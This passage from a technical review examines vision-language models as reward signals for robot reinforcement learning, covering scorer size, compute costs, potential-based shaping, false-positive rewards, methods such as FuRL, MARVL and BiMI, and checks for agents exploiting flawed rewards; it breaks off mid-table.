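A larger scorer raises c_score, and the early evidence suggested that this was money well spent. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on the kneeling task. They measured the quality of each reward by its EPIC distance from human labels, which for a yes-or-no task is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Here ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a label of 1 for kneeling and 0 for not kneeling. The distance is 0 for a perfect reward, about 0.71 for one unrelated to the labels, and 1 for one that is exactly backwards. It fell steadily as the model grew, by about the same amount each time the size was multiplied by the same factor. But the agents' success rate jumped from 0% with each of the three smaller models to 100% with the largest.

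A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that all four models give a half-crouch a score of 0.300, while their scores for a proper kneel rise steadily with size:

| Model | Score for half-crouch | Score for kneeling | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.300 | 0.285 | Half-crouch |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.291 | Half-crouch |
| Third | 0.300 | 0.297 | Half-crouch |
| Largest | 0.300 | 0.303 | Kneeling |

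The agent learns whichever pose scores highest, so its behavior doesn't change until kneeling scores higher than the half-crouch. This makes it hard to predict from the quality of a reward when an agent will start to succeed, as Rocamonde and colleagues also point out.

Each success rate comes from only two random seeds. The smallest model was OpenAI's original CLIP, while the other three came from a different project with different training data, so the models differed in more than size. The labelled images all came from a training run with the largest model. They may not include the postures that the smaller models wrongly rewarded, in which case the smaller models' rewards were worse than their EPIC distances suggest.

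Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend with CLIP models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured each model's precision (how often a rewarded step reached the goal) and recall (how often reaching the goal earned a reward) on recorded episodes from a simulated home. Larger models did better on both, and agents trained on their rewards earned higher true returns on goals they had not practised. These returns are averaged over many goals, so they could hide a sudden jump on any one of them.

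Both studies used CLIP models without fine-tuning. Later results show that fine-tuning can reduce error more than doubling a model's size. On RoboReward's benchmark, going from 4 to 8 billion parameters reduced Qwen3-VL's error by 0.14 before fine-tuning and by 0.18 after it. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 0.19 for the 4B model and 0.23 for the 8B model. The fine-tuned 4B model was slightly more accurate than the original 8B model and needed about half the computation per score. The fine-tuned 4B model was less accurate than GPT-5, but the fine-tuned 8B model was more accurate than every general-purpose model in the test.

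The earlier trend still holds within one family, where the larger model did better with the same training. Size is a poor guide to performance across families. Llama 4 Scout is many times larger than Qwen3-VL 4B, but it came 21st out of 22 with an error of 1.485, compared with 1.032 for the smaller model before any fine-tuning.

General-purpose models also keep improving, and by October 2026 GPT-6 Astra had overtaken RoboReward 8B. A specialized model may therefore need replacing within a year, although fine-tuning a newer model on the same data should restore much of the advantage of specialization.

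A model's average error can also hide large differences between robots. RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error in January, 0.665, but its error was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot. On another set of videos its error was 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testing the models on a few dozen labelled videos of the user's own robot would probably be a better guide than the overall ranking.

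A larger model does not necessarily make up for unfamiliar images. Luo and colleagues used the same large CLIP model that had been used to train the humanoid to kneel, and it still lowered the success rate on most of their robot-arm tasks. The type of model can also matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced GenReward's image network, DINOv3, with SigLIP 2 on the walking task, the return fell from 782 to 448, below the 640 achieved with the task reward alone. A model that is good at matching images with captions may not be the best for comparing images with each other.

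### How the number of tasks decides which method is cheaper

A method with a high initial cost can still be the cheapest if the user has enough tasks. For n tasks, the total is

total = F + n × v

where F is the cost of preparation and v is the cost of each new task.

GenRL and RLZero make a good comparison because they can use the same recordings and generate their goals in much the same way. GenRL has to train a policy inside its world model for each new instruction, which Sikchi and colleagues found took 3 to 5 hours on one GPU. RLZero takes about 25 seconds, most of it spent finding the recorded frames closest to the generated ones. Matching 32 generated frames against 5 million recorded ones requires 160 million comparisons, and Sikchi and colleagues expect that a database designed for such searches would be much faster.

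RLZero's speed depends on its pretraining, which takes 2 million updates for each body. The time this takes depends on the hardware, but at an assumed 20 updates per second it would be about 28 hours. The table below uses that figure and 4 hours per task for GenRL. It leaves out the recordings and the training of the video generator or world model, since both methods need something similar.

| Tasks for one body | GenRL | RLZero |
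|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 28 hours |
| 7 | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| 25 | 100 hours | 28 hours |
| 100 | 400 hours | 28.5 hours |

Under these assumptions, RLZero needs less total computing than the other method after seven tasks. If pretraining took 100 hours, the break-even point would be about 25 tasks. Only tasks for the same body count toward these totals, because a new body needs new recordings and new pretraining. Sikchi and colleagues tested 25 instructions across four bodies, with six or seven for each. At 20 updates per second, the two methods would have needed about the same amount of computing in this test if the researchers had run each instruction once.

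The count should include every instruction the user tries, because people often have to reword a prompt several times. With RLZero, each attempt takes 25 seconds. With GenRL, the user can look at each generated goal first and discard the obviously bad ones, but a goal that looks right and leads to the wrong behaviour adds another 3 to 5 hours.

Someone else may already have done the pretraining. Sikchi and colleagues, for example, downloaded a pretrained agent for their 3D humanoid. But the choice of pretraining method affects every later task. When they replaced their method with an alternative and repeated 19 of the instructions, the win rate fell from 84.2% to 71.6%.

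The recordings are easy to collect in a simulator, but collecting them can be the most time-consuming part of the work on a real robot. At five steps per second, 5 million steps would take nearly 12 days of continuous movement, and 12 million would take 28. For one or two tasks on a real arm, RoboReward's approach needs far less robot time, if a policy with some initial skill is available. GenRL and RLZero make more sense when the robot has already collected millions of steps for other reasons.

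Scoring methods can also spread their training over many tasks. The humanoid that learned to kneel from CLIP scores needed another 10 million steps for each new pose because Rocamonde and colleagues trained a separate policy for every prompt. Baumli and colleagues instead trained a single policy that takes both the instruction and the image as input. They trained it on many goals, using CLIP to provide the reward for each, and it could then attempt goals that were not in its training. Once such a policy exists, a new instruction needs no search or further training, so v is close to zero. However, the new goal has to be similar enough to the training goals, a restriction that does not apply when a policy is trained from scratch on one prompt.

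## Whether training converges, and on what

A user who trains an agent for millions of environment steps needs to know whether its behaviour will settle, how long that will take, and whether it will settle on the behaviour the user described. Any of these can go wrong on its own. *SRPO* (2025), a paper on training robot policies with progress scores, compared its own score with two simpler ones. With a pixel-based score, the policy learned very slowly. With a score from ImageBind, a general-purpose image model, it learned faster at first but levelled off at around 85%, so it converged without fully solving the task. A user also cannot tell from a flat reward curve whether a humanoid is kneeling or has found some other pose that the scorer rates highly.

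### A near miss that pays better than the goal

A reward can teach the wrong behaviour even if it ranks every pose correctly. Suppose that a scorer gives 1 for a proper kneel, 0.7 for a half-crouch and 0 for everything else. The humanoid can get into the half-crouch in 5 steps. The kneel takes 60 steps, all of them through poses that score nothing. In an episode of 100 steps, without discounting, the two behaviours earn

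half-crouch: 95 × 0.7 = 66.5

kneel: 40 × 1 = 40

An agent trained on this reward should learn to half-crouch. Kneeling would earn more only if the humanoid could reach the kneel within 33 steps, or if the half-crouch scored less than 0.42. Discounting further favors the half-crouch because the kneel comes so late. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Rocamonde and colleagues used, the half-crouch earns 10.8 and the kneel 0.8.

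A near miss can trap an agent that has to give it up to reach the goal, as when a gripper has to back away from a handle and approach it again from another side. The humanoid would avoid this trap if it could sink from the half-crouch into the kneel while still earning 0.7 a step. It would then earn 78.5 by doing both, and the best policy would end in a kneel.

An agent can end up in the half-crouch for two reasons. If 60 steps is the fastest possible kneel, crouching is the best policy under this reward, and neither more training nor better exploration will help. If a practised humanoid could kneel in 20 steps, kneeling would earn 80, and an agent that still crouches has not discovered the faster kneel, which better exploration could fix.

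### Paying for changes in the score

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a way to guide an agent with extra rewards without changing which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, uses a simulated bicycle to illustrate how poorly chosen extra rewards can change what an agent learns. The bicycle's designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

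In a simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, and each step forward adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this, because the same pair of steps then totals 2 − 4 = −2.

Potential-based shaping generalizes this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the task's reward

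F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Here Φ could be the VLM's score. Over an episode of T steps the bonuses cancel, except at the two ends:

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent earns 0.7 for getting into the half-crouch and, without discounting, nothing for staying there. The table shows the total reward for each of the two behaviours when the agent starts from a pose that scores 0. In the last two columns, the potential is set to 0 when the episode ends, which cancels whatever the agent gained from the score.

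| Behaviour | Score paid at every step | Changes in score | Changes, final potential 0 | The same, plus a true reward of 1 per kneeling step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-crouch from step 5 | 66.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Kneel from step 60 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 40 |

The theorem concerns the last column. Klassen gives the proof, which is short. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. With the shaping added, it becomes

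Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtraction is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

The guarantee requires a true task reward for the shaping to add to, because without one every policy earns the same, as in the fourth column. The potential must also be a fixed function of the state, and F must use the same discount factor as the training. If there is no discounting, the potential of the final state must be 0.

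A score computed from one rendered image, with a fixed camera and a frozen CLIP model, meets the second condition even if it is often wrong. Used as a potential, an inaccurate score of this kind may mislead the agent for a while, but it cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal. A score for a whole video depends on more than the current state, and a reward network that is repeatedly retrained is not fixed, so neither qualifies as it stands.

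The first condition is hard to meet when the task starts as a sentence, because nobody has a true reward for kneeling, which is why the user wanted a VLM. Rewarding changes in potential anyway, and leaving the final potential unchanged, gives the totals in the third column. The kneel now earns slightly more than the half-crouch, but only because the scorer ranks them correctly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the totals shrink to about 0.006 and 0.004, which would be very hard to learn from.

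Shaping is more useful when the environment can detect success but the agent seldom reaches it. The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, but Klassen points out that learning would be easy with the ideal potential, which is the best return available from each state. A progress score is a rough estimate of that return. Researchers are still working on combining shaping with pretrained models. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a VLM to guide the shaping, and *World Potential Model* (2026) turns pretrained world knowledge into potentials.

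Another option is to fade the bonus out. *LaGEA* (2025), a method for robot arms, adds a VLM reward only while the agent is failing and reduces its weight as the success rate rises. By the end, the agent is training almost entirely on the task's own reward, so a near miss that brought a high reward early on should no longer do so. This method also needs a true success signal, and the bonus would never fade for an agent that never gets past the near miss.

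### When a VLM reward is worse than no VLM reward

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested VLM rewards on long tasks with sparse rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and the grid world Minigrid, where the agent had to touch several objects in order. Each agent had a written walkthrough, which for Montezuma's Revenge ran to 97 instructions. At every step, a model compared the agent's behaviour with the current instruction and gave the cosine similarity as the reward. Once the agent had received a total reward of 2.0 for an instruction, the program moved on to the next one, whether or not the agent had carried it out.

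They compared this with DEIR, an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for seeing new things and does not use the instructions. The table gives a kind of average success rate over the subtasks for a version that used CLIP on the latest frame.

| Added to the task's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
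| VLM reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM reward and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |

The VLM reward did worse than the exploration bonus in all three games, and worse than no added reward. In Minigrid and Crafter, it also cancelled most of the exploration bonus's benefit. A second version, which used several frames, did somewhat better but still worse than no added reward.

Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on expert play, with about 80,000 labelled examples each for Minigrid and Crafter, so unfamiliar images only partly explain their errors. The models still gave high scores to videos played backwards, to instructions with "do not" added, and to pairs of tasks done in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

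The Crafter result is weaker evidence against VLMs than it looks. Huang and colleagues wrote a fixed list of instructions leading to a diamond and report that the list itself held the agent back, partly because it did not cover how to respond to zombie attacks. Even a perfect scorer would have rewarded the agent for following the same flawed instructions. They also deliberately excluded short tasks such as the humanoid poses, so their results do not contradict the kneeling experiment.

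### Why false positives do more harm than false negatives

A scorer can reward behaviour that does not follow the instruction (a false positive) or fail to reward behaviour that does (a false negative). Huang and colleagues argue that false positives are worse. To isolate these two errors from a VLM's other possible failures, they wrote simulated rewards that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. They used RND, a standard method, as the exploration bonus. The speed column shows wins divided by training episodes, averaged over five runs.

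| Added to the task's own reward | Reached the exit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | all runs failed |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| The same, but also paying a little for getting near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| The same, but paying for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

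In the second row, the agent gets no instruction rewards, as if the scorer missed everything, and it still succeeded every time. Small rewards for getting close to a target did more harm than removing instruction rewards entirely. When the order of the instructions did not matter, agents fixated on the last one, to walk left to the door, without first getting the key.

In that last result, the best policy under the reward was still the right one, since completing every instruction earned the most in total, but the agents failed to find it. They got stuck near the start, where one instruction was easy to satisfy, and the exploration bonus could not get them out in the time available.

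An agent rewarded only for following correct instructions was slower than one given only an exploration bonus, which surprised the researchers. The exploring agent had found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, while the instructions led the other down a ladder and along a conveyor belt. Even an accurate reward for following instructions can slow an agent down if there is a better route.

In another simulated test, they either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added rewards of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards hurt more, although each was only a tenth of the size of a correct one. However, the same percentage produces far more false rewards than missing ones, because a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals.

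Their theoretical argument treats the VLM reward as a guess h(s) at V(s), the highest return the agent could still earn from state s. A result from earlier work on guided reinforcement learning splits the shortfall of the learned policy into two parts. One comes from imperfect learning. The other, the bias, comes from the guess itself, and it is at most

(1 − β)γ × (U + O)

where β, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of the guess as it rises, and

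U = expected Σ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V(sₜ) − h(sₜ)), over states the best policy visits

O = expected Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ(sₜ)), over states the learned policy visits

Here Ṽ is the highest return under the modified reward. If the guess is never too high, in the sense defined in the proof, O is zero or negative and only U remains. U grows when the scorer misses good behaviour, but the agent's mistakes cannot increase it because it depends on where the best policy goes. O depends on where the agent goes, and the agent goes where the guess is high. For example, if the scorer rewards falling off a cliff, the agent falls more often, and each fall adds to O.

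The paper's theorem states that false positives increase the bias without an upper bound, but the proof shows only that the bound has no neat formula. If the guess lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, O cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. This is still a very loose limit for a task with a reward of 1 for success. The proof also compares upper limits, which does not establish that false positives are worse in any particular case. The simulated tests are better evidence that false positives are worse, though they cover one game.

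### Making the scorer more cautious

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI that accepts more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. The agent gets nothing until the similarity passes a threshold q, and then gets a single payment. They intend the threshold to let through at least 90% of the true matches in a set of examples. The payment is also smaller for instructions that the scorer detects all the time:

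r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

The bracket equals 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p(l) is instruction l's share of detections in the previous round of training. Suppose 60% of the scorer's detections are for climbing a ladder. Climbing the ladder then earns a reward of 0.4, while an instruction with 5% of the detections earns 0.95. Because the reward is given only once, the agent also earns nothing for staying in a state that nearly matches the instruction.

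| Added to the task's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The paper emphasizes the improvement of 67% on average over the plain VLM reward for this scorer. For someone deciding whether to use a VLM at all, the exploration bonus is the more useful comparison. BiMI alone scores lower than the bonus in every environment. Compared with the bonus alone, BiMI and the bonus together score clearly higher in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in Minigrid and much lower in Crafter, where they fall below even the 16.8 that agents reached with no added reward.

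Crafter also exposes a weakness in the p(l) term. The agent has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI gives a smaller reward for drinking because it happens often. The score was 10.7 with the threshold but without the p(l) term. The term makes sense only for tasks in which a frequent detection is probably a mistake.

### Scores that do not rise along a correct path

A simple check is to score a recording of a successful attempt at the task and see whether the score rises as the attempt progresses, much as Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the reward against the car's position in MountainCar. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simulated robot arm pressing a button. The similarity score tracked progress in places but did not rise steadily as the arm approached the button.

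They then trained agents on the VLM reward. When the task was to close a window, the gripper moved close to the window but never touched the handle. When the task was to open a door, the gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, again without touching the handle. The final image was a near miss, with the arm in the right place but the door still closed.

FuRL makes two changes. It adds two small networks to a frozen VLM, one for images and one for text, and trains them to put images in the right order. For an image that should score higher, o⁺, and one that should score lower, o⁻, the training loss is

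max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ)

where δ is the margin by which the better image should win. If the worse image scores 0.30, the better one 0.28 and the margin is 0.10, the loss is 0.12, and training pushes the scores apart until the order is right. Images from successful episodes should beat images from failed ones, and later images in a successful episode should beat earlier ones. Until the agent has succeeded once, FuRL ranks its failures by their similarity to a picture of the goal, which the user has to supply.

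The other change helps the agent get that first success. A second agent, trained only on the task's success signal, takes turns with the first within the same episode, and both learn from the combined experience. Fu and colleagues call this relay. If the VLM reward has got the first agent stuck, the second can move the arm somewhere else.

They tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, with five runs of a million steps for each:

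| Training | Average success | Opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 37% | 50% |
| VLM reward only, as in Rocamonde and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Success signal and VLM reward | 28% | 0% |
| The same, with relay | 54% | 80% |
| FuRL (relay and corrected scores) | 76% | 100% |

The third and fourth rows use the same reward. Relay changes only what the agent experiences, but it raised success at opening the door from 0% to 80%. The uncorrected reward was therefore good enough to learn from once the arm had opened the door a few times. The main problem was that the agent never got that far. Correcting the scores added another 22 points to the average.

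FuRL's advantage was smaller when the goal moved between episodes. FuRL averaged 64.6%, compared with 49.8% for the success signal alone. No method succeeded at inserting a peg or at picking up and placing an object, both of which require a grasp followed by a precise movement.

The VLM in these tests was LIV, a model designed for robot control. When CLIP replaced LIV, adding the uncorrected score to the success signal gave an average of 38%, about the same as the success signal alone. In the Meta-World tests by Luo and colleagues, agents trained on a success signal and CLIP scores averaged only 25.0%. The learning algorithms and many of the tasks differed, but the weight of the VLM reward may also have mattered. Fu and colleagues multiplied the VLM reward by 0.05 and found that large weights usually performed poorly.

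*MARVL*, published in February 2026, found that the scores from LIV and FuRL still fluctuated along a correct recording of the button task. Besides CLIP's tendency to group images by camera angle and match them to the wrong task, it blames irrelevant changes in the picture, which drown out small steps forward. It makes three corrections:

1. It fine-tunes CLIP on 500 simulator images taken from several angles. One network encodes the scene and another the camera view, and a decoder has to redraw the first scene from the second viewpoint. This forces the scene network to leave out the camera angle, and only that network goes into the reward.
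2. It splits the task into stages, each with a description and a target image. Within a stage, it shrinks every change in the image vector that does not lie along the line from the starting image to the target image. This is close to Rocamonde and colleagues' projection, except that MARVL applies it to directions between images as well as between texts.
3. It estimates the background level of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, sets a threshold θ, and passes each score x through 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(x − θ))), where κ controls how sharp the threshold is.

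With θ = 0.25 and κ = 50, for example, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.08 and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.92. The reward for the better image goes from one and a half times that for the worse one to about twelve times. The agent can still get a little reward for doing nothing useful, but much less than before.

On eight Meta-World tasks with sparse rewards, MARVL learned faster than FuRL and reached higher success rates. It matched Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on pressing the button and closing the window, and beat it on pushing an object and opening the door. When either the stages or the projection was removed, agents reached the same final success but took much longer. Without the threshold, they learned to open the door more slowly, and performance on the button task collapsed during training.

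The researchers collected the target images for the main tests by hand, so MARVL needs more input than a sentence. In a further test, a language model wrote the stages and an image editor drew the targets. Agents learned faster with these targets than with ones taken from the simulator, possibly because the drawings matched the text more closely. Their results also fluctuated more, which *MARVL* attributes mainly to flaws in the drawings.

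### How well accuracy predicts the result

If a reward model's accuracy predicted how well an agent would learn from it, users could avoid a lot of training. Lee and colleagues tested this in the Robomimic simulator, where agents had learned better from progress scores than from judgments of success or failure. Rounding the continuous progress scores to five levels made almost no difference, so they used the rounded scores.

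They measured the average error of the original model and of copies of the reward model saved at several stages of fine-tuning, using episodes the models had not seen. They then trained agents on three tasks with each model until learning levelled off. Agents trained with more accurate reward models did better. The correlation was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation in the agents' performance.

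This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The agent received a single reward at the end of each episode, 4 for a nearly finished task and 5 for a finished one, so it could not accumulate reward by keeping a task nearly finished. The agents also started from policies trained on demonstrations, and their behaviour probably stayed similar to the behaviour on which Lee and colleagues had measured the error. Finally, the reward models were mostly versions of one model at different stages, and these may be easier to rank than models with different weaknesses.

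Huang and colleagues found that agents trained on scores from their fine-tuned CLIP model did worse than agents without them, even though 98% of the matches the model accepted on test examples from Crafter were correct. (That figure needs some caution, because the F1 scores in the same table are inconsistent with the precision and recall beside them.) The test examples came from expert play, whereas an agent in training spends most of its time doing things no expert would do. To predict how training will go, a user should measure accuracy on the agent's own episodes and repeat the measurement as its behaviour changes.

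### Rewards that vary by chance or change over time

TADPoLe adds fresh noise at every step, so its score for the same image can vary, while CLIP's stays the same. Luo and colleagues warn that this randomness can make training runs end differently.

Random variation of this kind makes the best policy harder to identify but does not change which policy is best, because the learning algorithm maximizes the average return. Suppose two poses differ by 0.05 in average reward and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent would need about 128 scores for each pose before the difference was twice its standard error. Averaging four noise samples per frame would reduce that to 32 frames per pose but quadruple the computation per frame. Using the same noise every time would remove the variation, but it would also make any error from that particular noise permanent, and the agent could learn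 to exploit that error.

Results on the robot arm varied widely between runs. TADPoLe's success rate for opening a door was 40.0% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 49.0, which is what four complete successes and six complete failures would give. Its success rate for closing a window was 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 45.8, which matches three complete successes and seven complete failures. A user who trained only one agent would most likely have seen 0% on either task.

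The noise probably wasn't the main cause, however, because the agents trained with CLIP were just as inconsistent. Their 30.0% success rate on pressing a button had the same deviation of 45.8, and their 10.0% on opening a drawer is consistent with a single success in ten runs. On the standing humanoid, where both methods worked, TADPoLe's returns varied less between runs than CLIP's (8.8 compared with 16.9). Both sets of robot-arm agents also had a sparse success signal, so each run probably depended a good deal on whether the arm happened to succeed early.

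When the reward changes during training, the agent's value estimates may still reflect the old reward, and its stored experience may contain scores that the current reward would not give. Several methods still update the reward to improve it. RL-VLM-F retrains its reward network on new images, FuRL keeps adjusting its two small networks, and BiMI recalculates how common each instruction is after every round.

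In GenReward, Wang and colleagues freeze the networks behind the frame reward after the first 100,000 steps to keep the reward stable for the rest of training. Stability matters because the program stores each reward with the step it was given for and does not recalculate it later.

The drawback is that the networks learn only from the agent's early attempts. If the arm has never grasped the object in those 100,000 steps, the networks' estimate of which actions lead to a grasp is little more than extrapolation, and later successes will not improve it. GenReward can tolerate this because its agent learns mainly from the environment's own reward. An agent with no other reward would depend much more on the frozen estimate, and might do better if the networks trained for longer or restarted training after its first successes.

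## Testing a reward and catching an agent that exploits it

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that training an agent on a reward and watching what it does can be a misleading test of the reward. The agent may fail because of the learning algorithm even though the reward is fine, or succeed even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

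Testing the reward directly, before training, takes less compute and avoids both problems. But no test set contains everything an agent will try, so the user also has to keep checking the reward while the agent learns.

### Compare the reward with labelled states

The user needs images that range from clear failure to success, and a person to label each one 1 if it shows the goal and 0 if it does not. For the kneeling task, Rocamonde and colleagues took images from every policy saved during one training run, so the set included clumsy early attempts and good later ones.

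EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, then measures how far the scores are from the labels. Two rewards can differ and still have the same best policy, for example if one is double the other or adds potential-based shaping. Gleave and colleagues therefore remove any shaping from both rewards and compare what remains by correlation, which ignores scale. In a goal task, the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, so removing the shaping subtracts a constant and doesn't change the correlation. The distance is then D = √((1 − ρ) / 2), where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. Rocamonde and colleagues used this formula to compare CLIP models of different sizes. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, 0.5 gives 0.5, and 0 gives 0.71.

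With labels of 0 and 1, Rocamonde and colleagues show that the correlation is

ρ = (σ_label / σ_score) × (mean score of goal images − mean score of other images)

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a VLM answers "yes, kneeling" for 75 of 100 kneeling images and for 25 of 100 others. The means are 0.75 and 0.25, and both standard deviations are 0.5, so ρ is 0.5 and D is also 0.5. A scorer that guessed at random would get 0.71, so a distance of 0.5 is not very good.

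A reward can also have a small distance and still contain an error that ruins training. If 500 kneeling images all score 0.30, 499 other images score 0.20, and one image of a half-crouch scores 0.35, the correlation is 0.996 and the distance is only 0.05. But an agent that can hold the half-crouch will learn to do that instead of kneeling.

Gleave and colleagues prove a guarantee that makes the problem precise. The agent's regret, meaning the true return it loses by optimizing the wrong reward, is at most

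16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor. K depends on how well the test data cover what the agent will do. If the best policy under either reward makes some move 1,000 times as often as it appears in the test data, K is at least 1,000. An agent that spends all its time in the half-crouch makes K at least that large. With γ at 0.95, the limit exceeds 10,000, but no agent could lose more than 20 on this task, so the guarantee is worthless.

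Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for learned rewards in general. A sufficiently low test error guarantees a good policy, but a reward model whose error is low, though not low enough, can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimization takes the agent away from the situations in the data. A user should therefore include odd postures in the test set and check the highest-scoring images that don't show the goal, in addition to the overall distance.

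### Score each kind of failure separately

Averages over all failures are also misleading because most failures are easy to recognize. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a simulated robot arm's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward was the probability of success that *Robometer*'s model predicted at the last frame. Before fine-tuning, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and pulled the upper one in 14%.

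The reward passed the two checks people usually rely on. It separated successes from failures fairly well, and the success rate rose to 27% during training. But the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, to 25%. When the researchers trained the same policy on the simulator's own measure of success, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by less than 2 points.

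Their measure of separation was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. It was 0.850 overall. Between successes and wrong-drawer attempts it was only 0.539, little better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of the failures, and the other failures were easy to tell from successes, with an AUROC of about 0.914. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

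0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

To explain why both outcomes became more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(score / β), where β is the penalty's strength. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it could replace, even if it scores lower than success.

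The table applies this formula to the drawer task, with β set to 0.5 for illustration and every attempt given the average score for its kind.

| Outcome | Before training | Average score | Share from the formula | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

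Both kinds of drawer opening replaced attempts that achieved little. This leads to a check that a user can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, the right action on the wrong object, or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object attempts with the average for the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to produce more of them.

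On a second task the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks competed only with correct ones. Luo and colleagues predicted trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The check was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions before training. Each check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

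The evidence covers only two tasks, though. The check also needs a starting policy that already does something recognizable, so it would not have helped with a humanoid that begins by moving randomly. It covers only the kinds of failure the user thought to label, and training can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

A user without trusted labels might compare several reward models instead. Gleave and colleagues suggest that learned rewards are more likely to be correct when many of them agree. But reward models can agree and still be wrong, as in the drawer task. RoboReward 8B, which a different team developed, gave successes and wrong-drawer attempts the same average reward of 0.95, and training on it also increased wrong-drawer failures by about 12 points.

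If the check predicts trouble, the user has to change the reward, since training more gently only delays the problem. Luo and colleagues used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its original place, then rendered the frames again and scored those. An attempt that moves the wrong drawer then looks like one that did nothing. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures stayed at about 16%, and success rose as much as with the simulator's own signal. A cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

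The repair needs a simulator for training, but it also helped on a real robot. Over 120 trials per reward, policies trained on the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 11% for policies trained on the re-rendered version.

### Reword the instruction

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, about nine for each recording. Some paraphrases changed single words, some changed the grammar, and some switched between describing the action and describing the goal.

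Rewording alone could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. This instability was widespread among both proprietary and open VLMs, and it grew as the paraphrases differed more from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Models trained specifically to reward robots were much more stable, which is a reason to prefer them even when a general-purpose model has a similar average error.

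Not every change in score matters to an agent. In this made-up example, a scorer rates one finished and one unfinished attempt at covering a pot:

| Instruction | Finished | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
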